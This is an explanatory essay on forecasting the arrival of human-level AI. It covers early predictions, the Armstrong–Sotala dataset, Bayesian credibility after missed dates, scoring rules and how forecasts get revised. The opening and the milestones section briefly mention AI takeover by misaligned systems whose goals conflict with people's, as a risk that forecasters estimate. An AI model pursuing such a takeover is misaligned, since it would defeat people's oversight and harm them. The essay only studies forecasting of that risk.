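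According to *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's summary (Hamamoto, 2026), the group's members give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening, compared with 25–50% for a race at nearly full speed. Lifland estimates a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want) if the United States tries Plan A, and 25% if it races, though he is not at all confident in the exact numbers. Estimates like these help with a decision in a way that a date alone cannot, because they compare the results of different choices. For the same reason, Sarma and colleagues recommend making forecasts conditional on policy.

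Semafor's columnist compares the plan in *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. Larsen argues in *Plan A* that writing the plan as a story makes its difficulties easier to find, whereas contradictions can go unnoticed in more abstract proposals. The Semafor objection supports his point, since the story shows how much cooperation the plan needs.

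Putting a year in the title made the plan easy to misread. Twyman mistook 2040 for a new forecast, 13 years later than the old one, and called it good news. According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo expected AI to advance faster than the scenario shows. Changing the target date would also mean something different from changing a forecast. Alexander writes that if trustworthy AIs said in 2040 that they needed until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, people should give them until 2100.

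## Why a dated forecast is hard to test and revise

Researchers have been predicting the year of human-level AI since the 1950s, and critics of today's dates often point to the early failures. Those predictions did fail, but there is less evidence about them than is commonly believed. A missed date also reveals less about a forecaster than most people assume, because AGI can arrive only once and many forecasters give it a fair chance of arriving after the date they name.

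### Simon, Good and Minsky

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date this to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who checked early forecasts against the originals for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. In the same passage Simon expected people to keep jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face, so Muehlhauser doubts that he was predicting anything like HLMI. But Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do was still wrong in 1980.

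The mathematician I. J. Good made several forecasts, so his record also shows how an early forecaster revised a date:

| Year of forecast | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 13 to 30 years later, most likely 20 |
| 1962 | An explosion in science, led by machines | 1978 |
| 1965 | A machine that far surpasses any person intellectually | "More probable than not" by 2000 |
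| 1970 | The same machine | 1994, give or take ten years |

In the eight years from 1962 to 1970, Good's predicted date moved 16 years later. But he was more careful than Simon, because his 1965 forecast left almost a 50% chance that the century would end without such a machine.

The quotation behind the most notorious early date may not be genuine. In the *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Darrach checked this with other researchers, who often replied "give us 15 years". Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print and later called it "made up". According to Muehlhauser, a scientist who worked on the robot in the article said that Darrach had described things he never saw. The article also gets Alan Turing's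 first name wrong, calling him Ronald. Minsky might have said it and regretted it, but his own 1967 book is safer evidence of what he expected. He wrote there that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which was also wrong.

Other researchers were much less optimistic. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. The largest group's forecast has been right so far, but people rarely quote it.

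### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

The best-known attempt to study such forecasts systematically is *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). It used 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of these 95 dates to a single year and found that 34 (36%) were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The pattern looked the same for experts, non-experts and 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. They concluded that experts were no better than non-experts at predicting when human-level AI would arrive, and their study helped to popularise the idea that AI is always 20 years away.

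They also tested a theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. The theory failed, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected year of death.

The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to rest on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", which put Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and Good in both groups. They accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's field:

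| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

It therefore seems to be mostly AGI researchers and futurists who tend to name a date 10 to 25 years away. The groups are tiny, however, and the 54% is probably seven predictions out of 13.

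The collection is also a poor sample of opinion. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* leaves out duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries, which reduces the collection to 65 predictions. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of these came from the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, or people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Most of the predictions were made within 20 years of one another, so they can hardly show that AI has *always* seemed 20 years away. AI Impacts also found that people who volunteered a date in public named one roughly a decade earlier than similar people in surveys. Anyone who judges the field by its famous predictions will therefore think it was more optimistic than it was.

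Armstrong and Sotala give a better reason for doubt, which doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. People become good at a kind of judgement when they quickly find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who predicts AGI may wait decades for a single answer.

### What one missed date shows

Suppose forecaster A gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and forecaster B gives it 10%. An observer thinks that one of them has the right probability, and at first considers them equally credible. If 2027 ends without AGI, Bayes' rule weights each forecaster by the probability they gave to that outcome, which was 50% for A and 90% for B:

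A's new credibility = (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 36%

Without AGI by 2027, the probability of A drops only modestly, from 50% to 36%, even though newspapers would call its forecast wrong. It would have dropped only to 33% even if B had ruled out AGI by 2027. An arrival would have raised it to 83%, and so would have been far more informative.

The cost of a miss depends mainly on how confident the forecaster was. With B still at 10%:

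| A's probability of AGI by 2027 | A's credibility if it doesn't arrive |
|---|---|
| 30% | 44% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 70% | 25% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 1% |

Simon gave no probability, but his wording sounds close to certain, so his failed forecast should count heavily against him. Good's 1965 forecast deserves much more leniency.

The same arithmetic applies to current forecasters. In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes a distribution that Kokotajlo published for when AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, so Kokotajlo should lose little credibility if such AI hasn't arrived by that date. Ord expects readers to be less forgiving, because most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the forecast was wrong.

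### Scoring a forecast of one event

Forecasting tournaments use scoring rules, which turn a probability and an outcome into a penalty. The Brier score, a common one, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It is a "proper" rule, meaning that forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they report what they really believe. Someone who believes there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 can expect these penalties:

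- 0.21 for reporting 30% (0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²);
- 0.25 for reporting 50%;
- 0.30 for reporting 0%.

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probabilities they believe, but a single score is weak evidence of skill. Suppose A gives a 50% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2027 and B gives 10%. If it doesn't arrive, the squared-error penalty is 0.25 for A and 0.01 for B. But if the true chance was 50%, A's forecast was exactly right and B scored better by luck, which would happen half the time.

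Luck averages out over many events. Forecasters are well calibrated if things they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) note in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* that nobody can check this for an individual forecast, because there is only one outcome to compare it with. The arrival of AGI is a single event, and we may not know the outcome of a forecast for 2050 for another 24 years.

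Scoring the forecast every year doesn't solve the problem, because all the scores depend on a single arrival date. Suppose one person gives AGI a 1% chance each year and another gives it 10%. After nine years without AGI, their total squared errors are about 0.001 and 0.09, so the first person has a far better record. If AGI arrives in the tenth year, the totals become 0.98 and 0.90, and the second person has the better record.

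### When the date keeps moving away

A forecast that is always a few years away looks like an excuse, but it can be perfectly consistent. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't already arrived. The median wait is the number of years *n* for which the chance of no AGI falls to half:

0.9ⁿ = 0.5, so n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6 years

In December 2026, this person's median is mid-2033. If AGI still hasn't arrived by December 2030, their median will be mid-2037. It will have moved four years later in four years, even though the forecaster has made no mistake and hasn't changed their view of how hard AGI is.

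The date can justifiably recede even faster when the yearly chance of AGI is uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors*, Tom Davidson used a model in 2021 that treats each calendar year as a trial with the same, unknown chance of producing AGI. A simplified version gives equal weight to a 10% and a 2% yearly chance, which makes the median wait 13.6 years. After ten years without AGI, the 2% chance is more likely than before and the median wait is another 20.3 years, so the forecast date has moved almost 17 years later.

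This defence works only for people who think the chance of arrival is roughly the same each year. Forecasters who extend a trend towards a target, as AI 2027 did with METR's time horizons, expect the wait to shrink by a year every year. If their date moves later, the trend has slowed, the target has changed, or they have lost confidence in the method, and they should be able to say which.

Elon Musk's dates illustrate the difference. If the median wait for AGI were always 18 months, the chance of it arriving would be 37% per year. The chance of seeing no AGI between April 2024 and September 2026 would then be about one in three, so its absence would be only mildly bad luck. But Musk justified his 2024 date by the very fast growth of AI hardware, which implies that the chance rises each year. His predicted wait should therefore have become shorter, but it has not.

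### A probability for a fixed year

The chance of AGI by a *fixed* year follows a stricter rule than the median does. Foster and Stine (2021) explain in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* that ideal forecasts of a future event form a martingale, a sequence in which the expected next value always equals the current one.

The person with the constant 10% chance obeys this rule even though their median recedes. In December 2026 they give AGI a 52.2% chance of arriving by the end of 2033, seven years away. During 2027 one of two things happens:

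- AGI arrives (10% chance), and the probability jumps to 100%.
- AGI doesn't arrive (90% chance), and the probability falls to 46.9%, because only six years remain.

The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 52.2%. The expected change is therefore zero, even though a small fall is nine times as likely as a large rise.

The rule is that nobody should be able to predict the *average* change in a forecast, which takes account of size as well as direction. The direction alone can be predictable, and in the example above anyone can predict it and be right 90% of the time. So if AGI hasn't arrived, a slow decline in someone's probability for 2033 isn't a sign of bad forecasting. People often state the rule too strongly. *Martingale Score* (2025), a paper about reasoning in language models, says that a rational believer's current view shouldn't predict the direction of the next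 change, and FutureSearch says much the same.

A series of dates that keeps moving earlier is more suspicious, since the passing of time alone pushes a median later. According to Wilkinson and Ferro, the economist William Nordhaus showed that revisions to an efficient forecast of a single number should average zero, and that one revision should not help predict the next. If someone moves their AGI date earlier five times in a row, they were probably too slow to accept the evidence the first time. But they might also have had five real surprises, and one person's revisions are too few to tell which happened.

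### Which way the dates have moved since 2023

FutureSearch has collected revisions from 15 people and groups who published at least two precise forecasts, including Kokotajlo, Cotra, Erdil, Hassabis, the Metaculus community and FutureSearch itself. It compares their dates for when AI will do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than humans.

| Period | Direction of most revisions | Exceptions |
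|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | Earlier | A few, including the researcher Tamay Besiroglu |
| During 2025 | Later | Benjamin Todd |
| January to April 2026 | Earlier | None |

The dates have therefore not moved steadily in either direction. The trend of 2023 and 2024 did not continue in 2025, when the dates moved later, and that shift reversed a few months afterwards. This counts against the idea that forecasters keep making the same correctable mistake, at least since 2023.

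Over a longer period, forecasts have clearly moved earlier. Ord cites the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who observed that before ChatGPT, "short timelines" meant 10 to 20 years, while many people with "long timelines" now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. He also notes that Kokotajlo and Erdil, who were at opposite ends of the range of forecasts, have moved closer together since 2023, as Kokotajlo's dates got later and Erdil's got earlier.

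The tracker covers only 15 people, too few for a proper test. FutureSearch admits that its definition is a stretch for some of them, and it rounds all their forecasts to four points in time. People who publish repeated, precise forecasts may also be unusually willing to change their minds. The biggest problem is that the revisions are not independent. Three of the 15 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen) worked together on AI 2027, and nearly everyone was reacting to the same new models. According to FutureSearch, ChatGPT's success made people expect AGI sooner, a period dominated by xAI, Meta and Google's Gemini made them expect it later, and Anthropic's progress then made them expect it sooner again.

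### Moving milestones, excuses and hidden evidence

Judging by the history of AI, people will probably disagree about whether AGI has arrived, although all the calculations so far assume they will agree. Many early AI researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence, and in 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. By the time a computer beat the reigning champion in 1997, few people thought such a win meant that human-level AI was close. They were right to drop chess as a milestone, because the program could do nothing else. But people could also change a milestone after it is reached to rescue a failed forecast or to deny that a forecast came true.

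Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can see it clearly and plan for it, but once they are in the mist they can't say exactly when they entered it. A February 2026 article in *Nature* argued that current AI should count as AGI. Ord uses a stricter standard, though he accepts that the matter is already debatable.

Precise wording makes a forecast easier to grade but can make it less useful. Ord prefers to forecast when AI could take over if its goals conflicted with ours, or has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the pace of technological progress. A reader objected that these are different events and that people would argue for years about each one. Ord replied that a precise milestone, such as AI that can replace 99% of fully remote jobs, may depend on an irrelevant detail. The last 1% might stay with humans because the law requires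 a responsible person. Both are right, and a forecaster can avoid choosing between precision and usefulness by dating a precise milestone and explaining separately how it relates to the event that matters.

Conditions also weaken the test. If A's 50% assumes that nobody slows development, a 30% chance of a slowdown cuts the overall probability to 35%, as in the earlier example of a forecast that alarms governments. If observers can't agree afterwards on whether a slowdown took place, a miss then lowers A's credibility only to 42%, instead of 36%. Armstrong and Sotala point out that each caveat added to a prediction makes it more likely to be true but less informative about the future.

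Outsiders may also be unable to see the evidence. AI that automates AI research will appear first inside a company, which might not announce it for months. Sarma and colleagues consider this automation the most relevant early sign of rapid progress, and think the leading AI companies are best placed to measure it. But if only one company published its measurements, it could help its competitors or attract regulators, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the companies agree on standard measures, voluntarily or with a government's help.

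Several misses may amount to only one if the forecasts share a flaw. If A and B disagreed in the same way about five independent events, and A's events all failed to happen, A's credibility would fall from 50% to about 5%. But five forecasters who each extend METR's trend to 2027 don't provide five independent tests, because one flaw in the trend would make them all wrong. The field relies on a narrow set of methods, so Sarma and colleagues want funders to bring in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology. Forecasters also defer to one another, as the teams that cited the Metaculus median did. To limit this, one commenter on Ord's essay publishes their probabilities before adjusting them much for other people's opinions.

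### How to make a date testable

A forecaster can avoid much of the later argument about whether a forecast came true by writing the grading rule in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky did this in a bet with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI Forecast Ledger records that a Google DeepMind system scored 35 out of 42 points that year, exactly the gold-medal threshold. The problems and the threshold came from the contest, so neither side had to decide what counted as good mathematics.

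Rules for grading a forecast are less reliable when somebody else writes them afterwards. In 2016 the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The ledger lists this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. The increase shows that hospitals still wanted radiologists, but it doesn't show whether they read scans better than deep learning, which is what Hinton's stated claim was about.

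A forecaster can name a judge for milestones that no contest or statistic can settle, as Kurzweil and Kapor did for their bet and Metaculus does for its questions. The judge should have no stake in the answer and should agree to the criteria before anyone knows the outcome.

Intermediate milestones provide feedback that a date for AGI doesn't, and the LEAP panel's forecasts for 2025 and 2026 have begun to provide it. Milestones are most useful when forecasters disagree about them. Suppose forecaster A gives an 80% chance that AI will complete software projects of several weeks on its own by the end of 2027, and forecaster B gives 30%. If a reader initially considers A and B equally credible, A's credibility rises from 50% to 73% if AI reaches the milestone and falls to 22% if it doesn't. Either result is more informative than 2027 passing without AGI.

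Forecasters can also publish a log of their changes. The AI Futures Project's log links Kokotajlo's past dates to his original statements. It shows that in November 2023 he gave 2027 for the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs, and three months later he gave 2027 for AGI. A list of years alone would not show that the two forecasts were about different events.

A log becomes much more useful if it includes the probability for a fixed year, because statisticians can then check the revisions before AGI arrives. Foster and Stine show that if a probability starts at *p*, its squared changes should add up to *p* × (1 − *p*) on average by the time the question resolves. For a forecast that starts at 50%, that is 0.25. If someone goes from 50% to 30% and back twice, their squared changes already total 0.16 even though their forecast is still 50%, which suggests that they overreact to news.

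Foster and Stine tried their method on predictions of professional basketball games, where there are plenty of results to learn from. Wilkinson and Ferro have since proposed a test for repeated forecasts of the same event. This suits AGI better but requires the forecaster's full probability distribution at every revision. These methods can detect poor updating but not a poor starting point. A forecaster who began with far too low a chance of AGI by 2033, and then responded sensibly to each piece of news, could pass every check until AGI arrived.
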